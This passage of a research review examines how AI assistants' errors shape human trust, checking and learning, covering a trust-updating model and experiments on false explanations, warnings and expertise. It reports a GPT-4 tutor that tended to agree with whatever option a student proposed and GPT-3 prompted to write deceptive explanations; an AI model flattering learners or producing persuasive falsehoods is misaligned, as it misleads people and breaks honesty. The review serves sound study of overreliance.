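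According to the theory, people check the evidence less often when they think the AI is reliable. Trattner calculates this perceived reliability as follows:

> perceived reliability = (κρ₀ + m) / (κ + n)

Here ρ₀ is the reliability the person was told at the start, n is the number of the AI's verdicts they have seen, and m is the number of those that were right. The weight of the initial statement, κ, is measured in verdicts. If κ is 10, the statement counts as much as seeing ten verdicts.

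Suppose κ is 10 and two learners see the same ten verdicts, eight of them right. A learner told that the AI is always right starts with ρ₀ = 1 and ends with a perceived reliability of (10 + 8) / 20 = 0.90. A learner told that it is wrong a fifth of the time starts with ρ₀ = 0.8 and ends at (8 + 8) / 20 = 0.80. The warned learner trusts the AI less and so should check more often.

A warning's effect fades if no errors follow. The warned learner ends at 0.90 after ten correct verdicts and at 0.96 after forty.

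People who check whether the evidence meets the relevant rule before they read the explanation strengthen their memory of the rule. In the model, an unsuccessful check strengthens it as much as a successful one, because the explanation corrects the unsuccessful check. Reading the explanation without checking first adds only a small fraction of that strength. The memory fades over time, and once it is too weak, a person will not recognise that a new claim calls for the rule.

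An assistant that is always right may therefore teach people less than one they know to be fallible, which Trattner calls the accuracy paradox. Learners can copy every answer from the reliable assistant and score perfectly during practice without ever applying the rule.

In the simulation, people who believed the AI was always right, and whose AI was, checked an average of 16% of claims. Those warned about errors checked 40% when the AI made none, and people whose AI did make errors checked 57%. Ninety days later, accuracy without the AI was typically 2.4 percentage points higher in the warned group than in the first group, and 3.6 points higher in the group that had seen errors. Replacing the ordinary questions with flip tasks, which people can't answer by copying the verdict, raised checking to 100% and later accuracy by 5.8 points. These figures depend on Trattner's modeling assumptions,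 and the size of each gain varied widely with them.

#### How far the theory fits the experiments

Some of the results are consistent with the theory. In the statistics study, participants with less trust in the chatbot correctly reported more of its errors, as one would expect if doubt leads to checking. In Kumar and colleagues' first experiment, people benefited most from explanations when they had tried the problem first. Trying a mathematics problem isn't quite the same as checking an AI's verdict, but both make the learner do some of the work before reading the explanation.

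In the same experiment, people who read an explanation before trying the problem also learned from it. This is a difficulty for the theory, which assumes that reading without checking teaches little. Trattner acknowledges that this assumption is least plausible for beginners, who often learn well from worked examples. The more people learn from reading alone, the smaller the predicted advantage of a fallible assistant.

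The theory does not explain why learners in Steinbach and colleagues' experiment gained from feedback with an error in every message, because it assumes that a correct explanation follows every claim. The extra time these learners spent is also weak evidence that they were checking the feedback. Trattner predicts that extra effort teaches nothing unless it goes into applying the relevant rule, and time alone doesn't show whether a learner was doing that or was lost.

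The need for correct feedback is even clearer in the statistics study, where learners missed most of the errors. If nobody points out a mistake, the learner will probably count it as another correct answer. The learner who was told that the AI is always right saw two wrong verdicts out of ten. With only a 15% chance of noticing each error, this learner would notice 0.3 errors on average and put the AI's reliability at about 0.985 instead of 0.90. This calculation shows why unnoticed errors would do little to make anyone more careful. But it takes the formula beyond its intended setting, since Trattner explicitly excludes practice without correct feedback and everyday use in which errors go unnoticed.

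Undetected errors might even make learners check less. According to the theory, people check more when they are confident that they can evaluate evidence. Li and colleagues found that undetected errors lowered learners' self-efficacy. If this loss of confidence extends to evaluating the chatbot's replies, a learner who has been misled once may be less likely to question the next answer. Neither Trattner nor Li and colleagues tested this.

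#### Testing the theory

Seeing an assistant make mistakes could also improve later scores for reasons other than extra checks. People might become more cautious and reject more claims, both true and false. They might also pay closer attention to the explanations because a correction surprised them. Trattner therefore proposes an experiment in which the AI is always right but some participants are told that it sometimes errs. Everyone would see the same verdicts and explanations, and months later would judge new claims without the AI.

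If the theory is correct, the warning should help people who practised with questions they could answer by copying, but make almost no difference to people who practised with flip tasks, since they had to check the evidence anyway. If the warning helps the second group too, doubt must improve learning in some other way, perhaps by making people read more attentively.

Only a large experiment could establish that the warning makes almost no difference. Trattner estimates that researchers would need about 530 people in each condition to rule out an effect of more than two percentage points, and about 2,100 to rule out an effect of more than one. Steinbach and colleagues had 252 people across all four groups.

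Even a successful test wouldn't show what happens when a learner accepts a false rule. In Trattner's model, practice may strengthen a correct rule, but it can't teach a false one, and learners can't apply a true rule too broadly. The model can therefore describe a student who never learned when a variable has a median, but not one who learned from a chatbot that no categorical variable has one.

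## What remains after the AI is taken away

To find out whether learners keep using a false rule they picked up from a chatbot, researchers have people practise with a misleading AI, then test them on new cases without it. In one experiment, people who had practised with an AI that kept making the same mistake went on making it after the AI was gone. In another, the AI gave false reasons for right answers. This had a weaker effect, which was clearer in people's explanations than in their test scores. But training with a fairly accurate AI helped medical students diagnose lung cancer later without it. Most of these tests came within minutes of practice.

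### Right answers with false reasons

In *Don't be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2024) asked 160 people in the United States to identify buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. Participants read a description of each style and classified six photographs alone. They then classified twelve more, either with no AI or with the correct answer from GPT-4o. Some of those who got the answer also saw a correct reason, and others saw a false one. For example, GPT-4o might correctly label a building Art Nouveau but point to features characteristic of Art Deco. Finally, everyone classified six new photographs without help and described each style in their own words.

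| Help during practice | Correct during practice | Correct on the unassisted test | Score for own descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.83% | 51.25% | 57.20% |
| Right answers only | 87.92% | 65.42% | 62.38% |
| Right answers with false reasons | 86.04% | 63.33% | 54.58% |
| Right answers with correct reasons | 92.50% | 72.50% | 60.00% |

On the unassisted test, people who had seen false reasons scored 9 points lower than people who had seen correct ones, or about half a photograph per person. Spitzer and colleagues call the difference significant, although the corrected p-value was .085, above the usual threshold of .05. The statistics they report imply a 95% confidence interval from about 1 point in favour of false reasons to about 20 points in favour of correct ones.

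People who had seen false reasons also scored 12 points higher than people who had practised without AI. This advantage remained after adjusting for trust, mental effort and views of AI (p = .025). The false-reasons group scored 2 points lower than people who had seen only the answers, a difference of five answers out of 240. So there is little sign that the false reasons undid what people learned from seeing twelve photographs with the right labels.

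The result is clearer for the descriptions, which a language model graded from 0 to 5. The table shows these scores as percentages. People who had seen false reasons scored 54.58%, compared with 62.38% for people who had seen only the answers (p = .046). The false-reasons group also scored lower than people who had seen correct reasons or had no AI, but neither difference was significant.

Both results would make sense if people learned what the buildings looked like from the photographs and what to say about them from the text. Someone can recognise an Art Deco building because it resembles earlier ones, without being able to say what they have in common. When asked to describe the style, the same person may repeat a feature that GPT-4o wrongly gave as a reason. Spitzer and colleagues didn't test this explanation. If it is right, a test that asks only for the name of the style would miss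 much of what people had wrongly learned. GPT-4o also gave its reasons for individual photographs, so the false reasons may not have formed a single rule that people could apply to new buildings.

### Low scores without a false belief

When the AI was gone, people who had seen false reasons lost 22.7 points of accuracy and people who had seen only the answers lost 22.5. Spitzer and colleagues emphasise that the first group lost the most, but the difference is only 0.2 points. People who had never had the AI also lost nearly 10 points, perhaps because everyone could reopen the descriptions of the styles during practice.

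Scores can fall after AI help even when nobody has learned anything false. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people worked on twelve fraction problems with or without an AI, then on further problems alone. Those who had used the AI did better at first, but solved 57% of the later problems, compared with 74% for those who had always worked alone. The AI users also skipped more problems, so part of the gap may come from giving up sooner.

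The two groups may not have been fully comparable, though. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems. Someone in the AI group who couldn't do fractions could pass this check by submitting the AI's answers, so weaker participants may have stayed in that group but been excluded from the other.

*What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González et al., 2026) reanalysed the school mathematics experiment that KQED covered. On a 100-point scale, students who practised with a plain chatbot scored about 14 points higher during practice than students without one, but about 5 points lower on the exam that followed. The original analysis treated the lower exam score as statistically significant. But the researchers had assigned whole classrooms, of which there were only 44, and a method better suited to so few groups raised the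 p-value from .02 to .11. The exam result is therefore weak evidence that the chatbot did harm, whether through false content or lost practice.

An AI can also improve people's work without helping them learn more. Trattner cites an experiment by Wiles and colleagues in which management consultants did data-science tasks better with GPT-4. When they later answered questions without it, they knew no more than consultants who had used ordinary online resources.

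### A false rule learned from labels

Vicente, Matute and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning systems as mentors in human learning*, had 86 medical students examine simulated tissue samples of dark and light cells and decide whether each patient had a fictitious disease. In some samples, a false rule and the true one led to different answers. The students knew the true rule from the start. For some students, a sample was positive if most of its cells were dark, and for the rest it was positive if most were light. All had to apply the rule successfully to a set of training samples before they could go on.

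Half of the students then classified 60 samples with advice from a simulated AI, and the other half classified them alone. The AI gave correct advice on 50 samples but was wrong about all ten in which 40% of the cells were dark. It gave only the label "positive" or "negative", with no explanation, and the students never learned whether their answers were right. Afterwards, both groups classified 25 new samples without the AI.

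During practice, the students with the AI misclassified 35% of the samples that were 40% dark, compared with 1% for the other students. After the AI was taken away, they still misclassified 26%, again compared with 1%. They also tended to carry the error over to samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which had no right answer. They gave 76% of these the label that the AI had wrongly given to the 40% dark samples, compared with 39% for the students who had worked alone.

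A single false rule could produce both results, as Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues point out. Some students had learned that mostly dark samples were positive. If the AI's advice led one of them to lower the cut-off from half to 40% dark cells, that student would wrongly call a 40% sample positive and would also call an evenly divided one positive. But the student would still get every sample with 30%, 60% or 70% dark cells right, which is 15 of the 20 unassisted samples that had a correct answer. On a test without any 40% samples, the student would get full marks.

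The average of 26% doesn't show how many students thought this way. Each student saw five of these samples without the AI, so about a quarter of the students may have got all five wrong, or most may have got one or two wrong. The errors were unevenly spread, with more among students who said they had followed the AI more closely and among those who thought it was more accurate.

On the other unassisted samples, the students who had used the AI made almost no errors, while those who had worked alone made errors on about 2%. Vicente and colleagues take this as a small lasting benefit. Their statistical test treated several answers from one student as if they came from different people, which makes small differences look more certain than they are. This weakens the evidence for the 2-point gap but hardly affects the conclusion about the 25-point gap.

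The students in this experiment picked up the error from labels alone, even though they had already learned the correct rule and could see the cells for themselves. Vicente and Matute (2026) found in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* that a warning about AI errors can weaken the effect.

### Misleading explanations during a test

A persuasive explanation might make a wrong label more convincing. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* with 111 medical students who had not yet begun their main clinical training. The students answered 25 questions like those in the US medical licensing exam. A third saw correct AI explanations, a third saw misleading ones and a third saw none. Many of the misleading explanations were half-true, drawing a false conclusion from accurate premises.

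According to Solan's news report *Study* (2026), students got 21% of the questions right without explanations, 23% with correct explanations and 9% with misleading ones. Both kinds of explanation made students more confident. When students saw misleading explanations, 70% of their wrong answers were the ones the explanations supported.

Teng and colleagues conclude that false explanations did more harm than correct explanations did good, but the size of the difference is odd. Judging by the figures, students chose the wrong answer that a misleading explanation supported about 64% of the time, compared with about 20% when they saw no explanation. If students were so easily persuaded, a correct explanation should have led many more than 23% of them to the right answer. Perhaps the correct explanations pointed to an answer less clearly than the misleading ones did.

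In an experiment by Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), 257 medical students made 3,855 diagnostic decisions with an AI. Explanations raised accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when it was wrong. The AI was right in 73% of cases, so explanations raised accuracy by about 3 points on average.

In both experiments, students could read the explanations while they answered, so the results don't show what they went on believing afterwards.

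### Training with a fairly accurate AI

Two field experiments at a large teaching hospital in China give a more favourable picture. In *Predictive AI Can Support Human Learning while Preserving Error Diversity*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) studied medical students with no experience of reading scans as they learned to judge whether small lung growths (nodules) were cancerous. The researchers knew the correct diagnoses from tissue examinations or, for benign nodules, from three years of follow-up.

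In the first experiment, 336 students attended a 25-minute workshop in which an instructor discussed ten cases. For half of the students, the material included an AI's outline and measurements of each nodule and the AI's estimate of the probability of cancer. The students then diagnosed 30 scans. Among those who diagnosed the scans without AI, students who had trained with it were right 71% of the time and students who had not were right 68% of the time, a difference of about one scan per student.

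The students who had trained with AI were more accurate overall because they raised fewer false alarms, but they caught a smaller share of the cancers, by about 5 percentage points. There were 15 cancers among the 30 scans, so this is less than one extra missed cancer per student, and the evidence for the drop is weak (p < .10). A missed cancer may matter much more than a false alarm, though, so the higher accuracy isn't clearly an improvement.

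The second experiment, with 240 other students, had better results. He and colleagues compared the students' diagnoses of the last 15 scans, which everyone made without AI:

- Students who had never had AI were right 78% of the time.
- Students who had seen the AI's outlines and probabilities during training were right 82% of the time.
- Students who had used the AI on the first 15 scans were right 88% of the time.

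Both groups that had used AI also caught more of the real cancers than the students who had never used it, although the evidence was again weak for the group that had used it only in training (p < .10).

These students' AI and the one in the tissue experiment were both right in five cases out of six, so a better AI doesn't seem to explain why these students improved. The students also resisted wrong advice about equally well. In the first cancer experiment, those who had the AI while diagnosing went against it in about two-thirds of the cases where it was wrong, and the students in the tissue experiment rejected its wrong advice 65% of the time.

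A more likely explanation is that the students started at different skill levels. In the tissue experiment, students without AI made almost no errors, so the AI could teach them little but could introduce many errors. The students in the cancer experiments were beginners at a hard task, and an AI that was right 83% of the time was more accurate than they were. The instructor in the workshops may also have helped.

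The pattern of errors probably matters too. The simulated AI in the tissue experiment made the same mistake ten times, which gave students a rule to learn. He and colleagues don't report whether the AI's five errors on the 30 scans had anything in common. Students could have learned a false rule only if the errors shared a pattern, and even then the average accuracy might not show it, because a student might improve on most scans while getting worse on one type.

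He and colleagues checked whether students tended to make the same errors, as one would expect if they had learned the same false rule. They simulated panels of three students who decided by majority vote. If students' errors are unrelated, two members of a panel will rarely be wrong about the same scan, so a panel does much better than an individual. That advantage shrinks as their errors overlap more.

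In the second experiment, panels of students who had never used AI were right 82% of the time, 5 points below the rate expected if their errors were unrelated. For students who had used AI on the first 15 scans, the shortfall was 3 points, which gives no sign of a shared false rule. For students who had seen AI only in training, it was 6 points, slightly more than for those who had never used it. The difference could mean that they had picked up a common error, but the overlap alone can't show whether that error came from the AI.

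### Tests minutes after practice

The whole experiment on building styles, including the unassisted test, took participants about 15 minutes. In the second cancer experiment, the students who had AI on the first 15 scans lost it halfway through the task. Such tests can show that an AI affected people's next few decisions, but not whether a student will remember a rule for the months before it matters in an exam or a clinic.

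These experiments also can't easily separate a belief from a habit. A medical student who has just called several samples with 40% dark cells positive may keep doing so for a few minutes without believing that the rule has changed. The next day, the student might return to the original rule and make no errors. Asking students to write down their rule would help to distinguish belief from habit. Vicente and colleagues recommend testing people after a longer break.

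The effect of a false explanation could shrink with time as people forget it, or grow if they remember the false rule but forget the facts that conflict with it. A false belief can also influence the evidence that people gather. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, most physicians gave more doses of a drug to simulated patients whom an AI had wrongly classified as highly sensitive to it. They then judged the drug more effective for those patients. A trainee who acted on a false rule in this way might find that experience seemed to confirm it. None of these experiments tested how well a false belief survives an explicit correction.

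A longer study also needs a comparison group. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) followed people for four weeks as they judged whether information was true or false, with and without an AI. During that time, they became less accurate at judging new items without the AI. But the study had no comparison group, as Trattner notes, so their accuracy might have declined even if they had never used the AI, for example because they grew tired of the task.

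With a comparison group, researchers can follow the gap between people who used the AI and people who didn't. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues recommend splitting any change in this gap into the changes in each group:

> change in gap = change in the AI group − change in the comparison group

The gap in error rates between students who used the AI and students who worked alone can overstate how far a false rule has worn off, because it also shrinks when the students who worked alone get worse. In Vicente and colleagues' experiment, the students who had used the AI misclassified 26% of the samples with 40% dark cells, and those who had worked alone misclassified 1%. Suppose a second test a month later had found error rates of 15% and 10%. The gap would have shrunk by 20 points, from 25 to 5, but only 11 of those points would come from improvement among the students who had used the AI. The other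 9 would come from the students who had worked alone making more errors, perhaps because they were forgetting the correct rule.

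## Wording, length and warnings

A wrong answer is usually more convincing when the AI gives reasons for it, sounds sure and doesn't contradict itself. Longer answers also make readers more confident, whether or not the answers are true. But people often accept a wrong answer that comes with no reasons. Researchers have tried to weaken these effects with shorter answers, links to sources, expressions of doubt and warnings. Several of these changes led people to accept fewer false statements, but there is much less evidence that they help people learn.

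### False labels and false explanations

*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) separated the effect of an AI's true-or-false label from the effect of its explanation. The researchers had 589 people in the United States rate 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, participants saw feedback from an AI and could change their answer. Some saw only a label saying that the headline was true or false, while others also saw an explanation. Everyone got both accurate and false feedback. To produce the false explanations, the researchers had GPT-3 complete sentences such as "This is true because" for false headlines.

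The researchers' regression results imply these average ratings after the feedback:

| Headlines | Accurate label | False label | False label with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | 1.68 | 2.39 | 2.64 |
| True | 3.62 | 2.61 | 2.36 |

The false label changed belief more than the explanation did. It raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.01. Adding a false explanation moved each rating by another quarter of a point, enough to make people rate false headlines slightly more believable than true ones. Their average rating for false headlines was still below 3, the middle of the scale.

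Danry and colleagues give larger figures for true headlines, a drop of 1.72 from the label and a further 0.72 from the explanation. These are interaction terms, or differences between the effect on true headlines and the effect on false ones. The 1.72, for example, is the fall of 1.01 for true headlines plus the rise of 0.71 for false ones. Similarly, the 0.32 they report as the added effect of explanations on false headlines includes a small drop in belief that came from honest explanations.

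Another 610 people rated trivia statements instead of headlines. A false label raised their belief in false statements by 1.19 points, and adding an explanation made no significant difference. Perhaps people knew so little about the obscure trivia that they accepted the AI's verdict without needing reasons.

The researchers also conclude that false explanations are more persuasive than honest ones, because false explanations changed ratings of headlines by 0.68 points on average and honest ones by 0.39. But the difference may reflect people's initial ratings more than the quality of the explanations, since someone who already leans towards the right answer has less room to move when an honest explanation confirms it.

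Bad logic made the false explanations less convincing. If a false headline claims that a town's water causes baldness, one explanation might say that the water contains a chemical that makes hair fall out, which would support the headline if it were true. Another might say that the water comes from a river and that many residents are over sixty, which wouldn't support the headline even if both statements were true. For false headlines, the average belief rating was about 2.6 with logically valid explanations and 2.35 with invalid ones. Belief was about the same with an invalid explanation as with a false label alone. For true headlines, the logic made almost no difference.

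Checking the logic would not have helped the student who learned that categorical variables have no median. That conclusion follows from the premise that the groups have no order, but the premise is false.

These results come from an old model whose text the researchers made misleading on purpose and then filtered for quality. A current chatbot's accidental errors might be more convincing, because it writes better, or less convincing, because nobody has selected the most persuasive ones. Participants also gave their final ratings straight after reading the feedback, so the experiment doesn't show how long the false beliefs lasted.

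### Contradictions and sources

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, studied answers closer to those a chatbot normally gives. Their 308 participants each answered eight factual questions with the help of a made-up AI called Theta, which was right half the time. The researchers wrote Theta's replies with ChatGPT and varied whether each included an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. They chose questions that fewer than half of pilot participants had answered correctly, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil.

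| Theta's reply | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| With explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Without an explanation, people agreed with wrong answers more often than right ones, probably because the researchers had picked questions on which the wrong answer seems plausible. Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. They also made people less curious. When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, 65% of participants wrote a follow-up question they would like to ask, compared with 28% when it included one. Learners who feel no need to ask another question lose one chance to discover the mistake.

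Sources did better, raising agreement with right answers and lowering it with wrong ones. But 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a link. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't. Participants chose whether to click, so the sources may not explain the whole difference. The links also led to real pages with mostly accurate information, which is not always true of the sources a chatbot offers.

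Whether to include an explanation depends partly on how often the AI is right. When Theta was right half the time, people did slightly better with sources alone (53% correct) than with sources and an explanation (51.5%). If Theta had been right 90% of the time and people had responded in the same way, they would have answered about 69% correctly with sources alone and 74% with an explanation as well. But they would still have accepted more of Theta's wrong answers when they saw an explanation.

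Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, Theta wrote that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes the share roughly half. People agreed with 70% of the wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% when it didn't. The researchers didn't assign the contradictions at random, and only three questions had them, so something else about those questions could explain part of the gap. Even so, most people accepted answers that they could have refuted using numbers in the same paragraph.

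### Length and confident wording

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) reports experiments in which people saw AI answers with explanations of three different lengths. People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

Length may even be a sign that an answer is unreliable. *Verbosity ≠ Veracity* (2024) found that four language models were less certain of their answers when they wrote more. An uncertain model sometimes repeated the question or went off topic before giving any useful information. The test used questions that a model could answer in a few words, so it doesn't show that a long explanation of a difficult idea is less reliable than a short one.

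The wording of an answer affected readers more predictably. In the experiments that varied length, people were least confident when the explanation began with a phrase like "I am not sure", more confident with "I am somewhat sure", and most confident when the AI sounded certain. This held for every model and type of question tested. Such phrases could help readers a good deal if the AI used them mainly when it was likely to be wrong.

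Readers' own confidence is a poor guide to whether they are right. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people checked factual claims with different kinds of help, including AI explanations. Their average confidence in their wrong judgements was above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Accepting answers without much thought

People may not check an answer even when they could work it out for themselves. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran three experiments with 1,372 people, using problems with a tempting wrong answer. In a problem of this type, a notebook and a pen cost £2.20 together, the notebook costs £2 more than the pen, and the question is how much the pen costs. Many people first think of 20p, but then the notebook would cost £2.20 and the total would be £2.40. The correct answer is 10p.

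Participants could consult a chatbot that the researchers had altered to give wrong answers about half the time. In one experiment, people with access to it used it on about half of the problems, according to Ars Technica's *“Cognitive surrender” leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds* (2026). The 25-point rise and 15-point fall in accuracy that Trattner cites come from these experiments.

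Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny, in place of one's own intuition or reasoning. They found more of it among people who trusted AI more, and among those who enjoyed thinking less or scored lower on a measure of reasoning ability. Researchers can't establish this state of mind from answers alone, because someone who checks a wrong answer, misses the mistake and accepts it gives the same answer as someone who never checked.

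The third experiment suggests that many participants could have done better. Half of the 450 people in it earned a 20-cent bonus for correct answers and learned immediately whether each answer was right. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that this half rejected 42% of the AI's wrong answers, while the other half rejected 20%.

The experiment combined the bonus with feedback, so it can't show which one helped. The feedback may have mattered more, because learners in the statistics study also earned a bonus for reporting errors, yet seldom reported one correctly. The two tasks were quite different, so this is only weak evidence. If feedback did matter more, money won't do much for students working alone, who rarely find out straight away that the chatbot has misled them.

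### Believing less, detecting more and learning more

A change to a chatbot can reduce the number of false statements people accept without helping them recognise which statements are false. Suppose a chatbot makes 100 statements, ten of them false, and a learner accepts 90% of the true statements and 90% of the false ones. The learner accepts 81 true statements and nine false ones. If a warning makes the learner more sceptical of everything, so that they accept only 60% of each, they accept 54 true statements and six false ones. In both cases, a tenth of the statements they accept are false.

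A learner who had become better at detecting falsehoods might still accept 81 of the true statements but only six of the false ones. Even that learner may not have learned more, since someone can reject a false rule without learning the true one. Only an unassisted test would show whether the learner had learned the true rule.

In the experiment with Theta, sources improved detection in this sense, because participants agreed less with wrong answers and more with right ones. Kim and colleagues didn't test what participants remembered.

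#### Shorter answers and constant doubt

Li and colleagues (2026) tested two changes to a chatbot that helped people learn a science or mathematics subject. One version gave shorter answers, and another expressed uncertainty in every reply. The 2026 study, like their earlier one, was a quasi-experiment.

Shorter answers helped learners detect errors in logic, probably because two conflicting statements are easier to compare when there is less text between them. But shorter answers did not make learners more likely to consult other resources. A false premise, such as the claim that groups have no order, looks no more suspicious in a short answer than in a long one, and someone who doesn't already know the subject has to look elsewhere to find out that it is false.

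When the chatbot constantly expressed uncertainty, learners were less likely to adopt wrong answers, but the effects on learning were mixed. If a chatbot always says it may be wrong, learners can't tell which replies to check and may become equally wary of all of them. A student who distrusts an explanation and gives up on the topic avoids a false belief but still doesn't learn the correct answer. Li and colleagues suggest that the expressions of doubt need to be more credible, and that learners need help to stay engaged when they stop using the chatbot.

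#### A disclaimer in a university course

In spring 2024, Bo, Kumar and colleagues tested a written reminder in a database course at a Canadian university (*Disclosures & Disclaimers*, 2024). The 199 students first answered a difficult question alone, choosing every correct option from a list of five. They could then revise their answers with help from a tutor based on GPT-4. For some students, the tutor ended each reply with a reminder that it had limitations and that they should check what it said.

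The tutor handled this question badly, partly because it tended to agree with whatever option a student suggested. After students used it, their average score fell by 0.10 out of 1, while their average confidence in their answers rose by almost one point on a seven-point scale.

Students who saw the disclaimer lost 0.05 of a mark and the others lost 0.14. Bo and colleagues conclude that disclaimers may reduce overreliance, but the evidence is fairly weak (p = .06). Those with the disclaimer also changed their answers slightly less, though this could easily be chance. On a question where the advice was mostly bad, changing less would protect a student's score even if the student didn't know what was wrong with the advice. The same caution could have lost students marks where the advice was good.

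The students who saw disclaimers wrote longer messages to the tutor, 26 words on average compared with 22. Bo and colleagues suggest the reminder may have prompted them to explain their own thinking. They didn't give the students a later test without the tutor, so it's unclear whether this led to any learning. Many students said they would rather have a tutor that was guaranteed to be reliable, or at least one that cited the course material so they could check its claims.

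#### Warnings before using an AI

Vicente and Matute did test people after taking the AI away. They ran three experiments with the tissue-sample task from the earlier study of medical students. The simulated AI gave only labels and was always wrong about one mixture of dark and light cells.

In the first experiment, some of the 175 university students read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, and others read that 80% were correct. The rest read nothing about its accuracy. The second and third experiments, with 198 and 243 people recruited online, used a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The table shows how often people misclassified the kind of sample that the AI always got wrong.

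| Experiment | Message | Errors with the AI | Errors after its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 1 | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | None | 29% | 19% |
| 2 | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| 2 | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 3 | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | General warning, but never had the AI | 4% | 6% |

In the second experiment, people who saw the warning made significantly fewer errors overall. In the first, the groups differed significantly only at the halfway point of the task. By then, people who had read nothing about the AI's accuracy were following its bad advice more often than at the start, while those who knew that 20% of its advice was wrong had stayed cautious. This fits Trattner's idea that people check an AI's advice less as the AI comes to seem reliable.

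The third experiment is harder to interpret. The warning made almost no difference while the AI was on. Vicente and Matute conclude that it helped afterwards, because the unwarned group then differed significantly from people who had never had the AI, while the warned group did not. But as with the half-wrong and all-wrong feedback in the mathematics experiment, the two groups should be compared directly, and the difference between the warned and unwarned groups was not significant.

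Still, in all three experiments, people who had read that 20% of the AI's advice was wrong, or had seen the general warning, made fewer errors after the AI was gone than people who had seen no message. The differences were 12, 14 and 9 percentage points. Chance alone is unlikely to explain such a consistent pattern, so warnings probably do reduce the errors people carry over, at least in this task. In the first experiment, the message about wrong advice didn't noticeably affect accuracy on the other samples, where the AI was right, so people had not simply become suspicious of everything.

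The evidence that warnings stopped people from applying the false rule to new cases is weaker. Warned and unwarned participants followed the AI's earlier bias about equally often when they judged new samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells. In the second experiment, warned participants did so 59% of the time and unwarned participants 66%, a difference that was not significant.

People who knew that the AI made mistakes also did not reliably avoid them. In the second experiment, 82% of the people who had seen no warning said afterwards that they had noticed errors in its advice. In the first, the students who had read nothing about the AI's accuracy estimated that 22% of its advice was wrong. This was closer to the true figure of 17% than the estimates of either group that had been given a number, yet these students made the most errors on the samples in question.

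Participants in these experiments had practised the correct rule and could see the cells for themselves, so if the warning made them doubt the AI, they could go back to a method they already knew. In ordinary study, students often lack this advantage. A student learning about medians for the first time from a chatbot may take the same warning just as seriously, but has no earlier rule to return to.

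## Who notices the errors: novices and experts

A warning can make learners suspicious, but they still need some knowledge of the subject to check the chatbot's answer against, and beginners often have none. When researchers measure what people actually know, the evidence mostly shows that knowledge helps. People who only feel knowledgeable are no better protected, and the results for reasoning skill and experience with AI are mixed.

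### Checking an answer against what one knows

A learner can catch a false statement by comparing it with their own knowledge only if they know something relevant, are right about it, remember it while reading, and notice the conflict. Someone who knows the relevant fact for only one false statement in five can catch at most a fifth of the errors this way, however carefully they read.

Some of the learners Li and colleagues interviewed checked only the answers that conflicted with their own beliefs. This saves time for someone who knows the subject well. But the student who asked about medians had no belief about whether categories can have an order, so the false rule didn't conflict with anything they believed.

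As Li told Stevens News, the strategy also fails people whose prior knowledge is wrong. Suppose a student has learned from a textbook that a long tail on the right always puts the mean to the right of the median. If a chatbot repeats this rule, the student sees no reason to check. If it correctly gives the Poisson distribution as an exception, the student may decide that the chatbot is wrong.

Knowledge helps only if it comes to mind at the right moment, and it often doesn't, as psychologists have found with readers of fiction.

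### Learners who knew more

In the statistics experiment, participants with less prior knowledge had a larger drop in practice accuracy when the chatbot made errors. Women also had a larger drop, for unclear reasons. Non-native English speakers and people with less experience of chatbots were less likely to report errors. Stevens News doesn't list people with little prior knowledge in this group, so their larger drop in accuracy doesn't show that they noticed fewer errors.

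Li and colleagues compared these participants with people whose chatbot made no errors. A correct chatbot probably helps beginners most, so some of the beginners' drop may have come from missing that help rather than from believing something false.

The mathematics experiment with wrong feedback gives more direct evidence about detection. Steinbach and colleagues measured prior knowledge by learners' scores on the questions before each lesson. Learners with higher scores were better at recognising when feedback was wrong, but prior knowledge made no significant difference to how the errors affected learning gains.

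Recognising the errors may still have helped. The same questions followed each lesson, so someone who got them right at the start couldn't improve, whatever feedback they saw. The experiment was also small enough to miss a moderate difference between people with more and less knowledge.

Students who have studied a subject can be very good at detecting errors when asked to look for them. *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions* (Deutsch and Oca, 2026) tested 38 engineering students on four solutions by GPT-5.1, two of them wrong. The problems were in mechanics and in electricity and magnetism, and every student had taken or was taking a course in at least one of these. The students rejected the wrong solutions 92% of the time. They also rejected the correct ones 21% of the time, so some of their success may have come from general suspicion.

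Learners in the statistics study reported far fewer errors, but nobody prompted them to judge each answer, so the gap between the two studies doesn't measure how much knowledge helps people notice errors. Deutsch and Oca didn't have a group of beginners do the same task as the engineering students.

### Tutors and other adults

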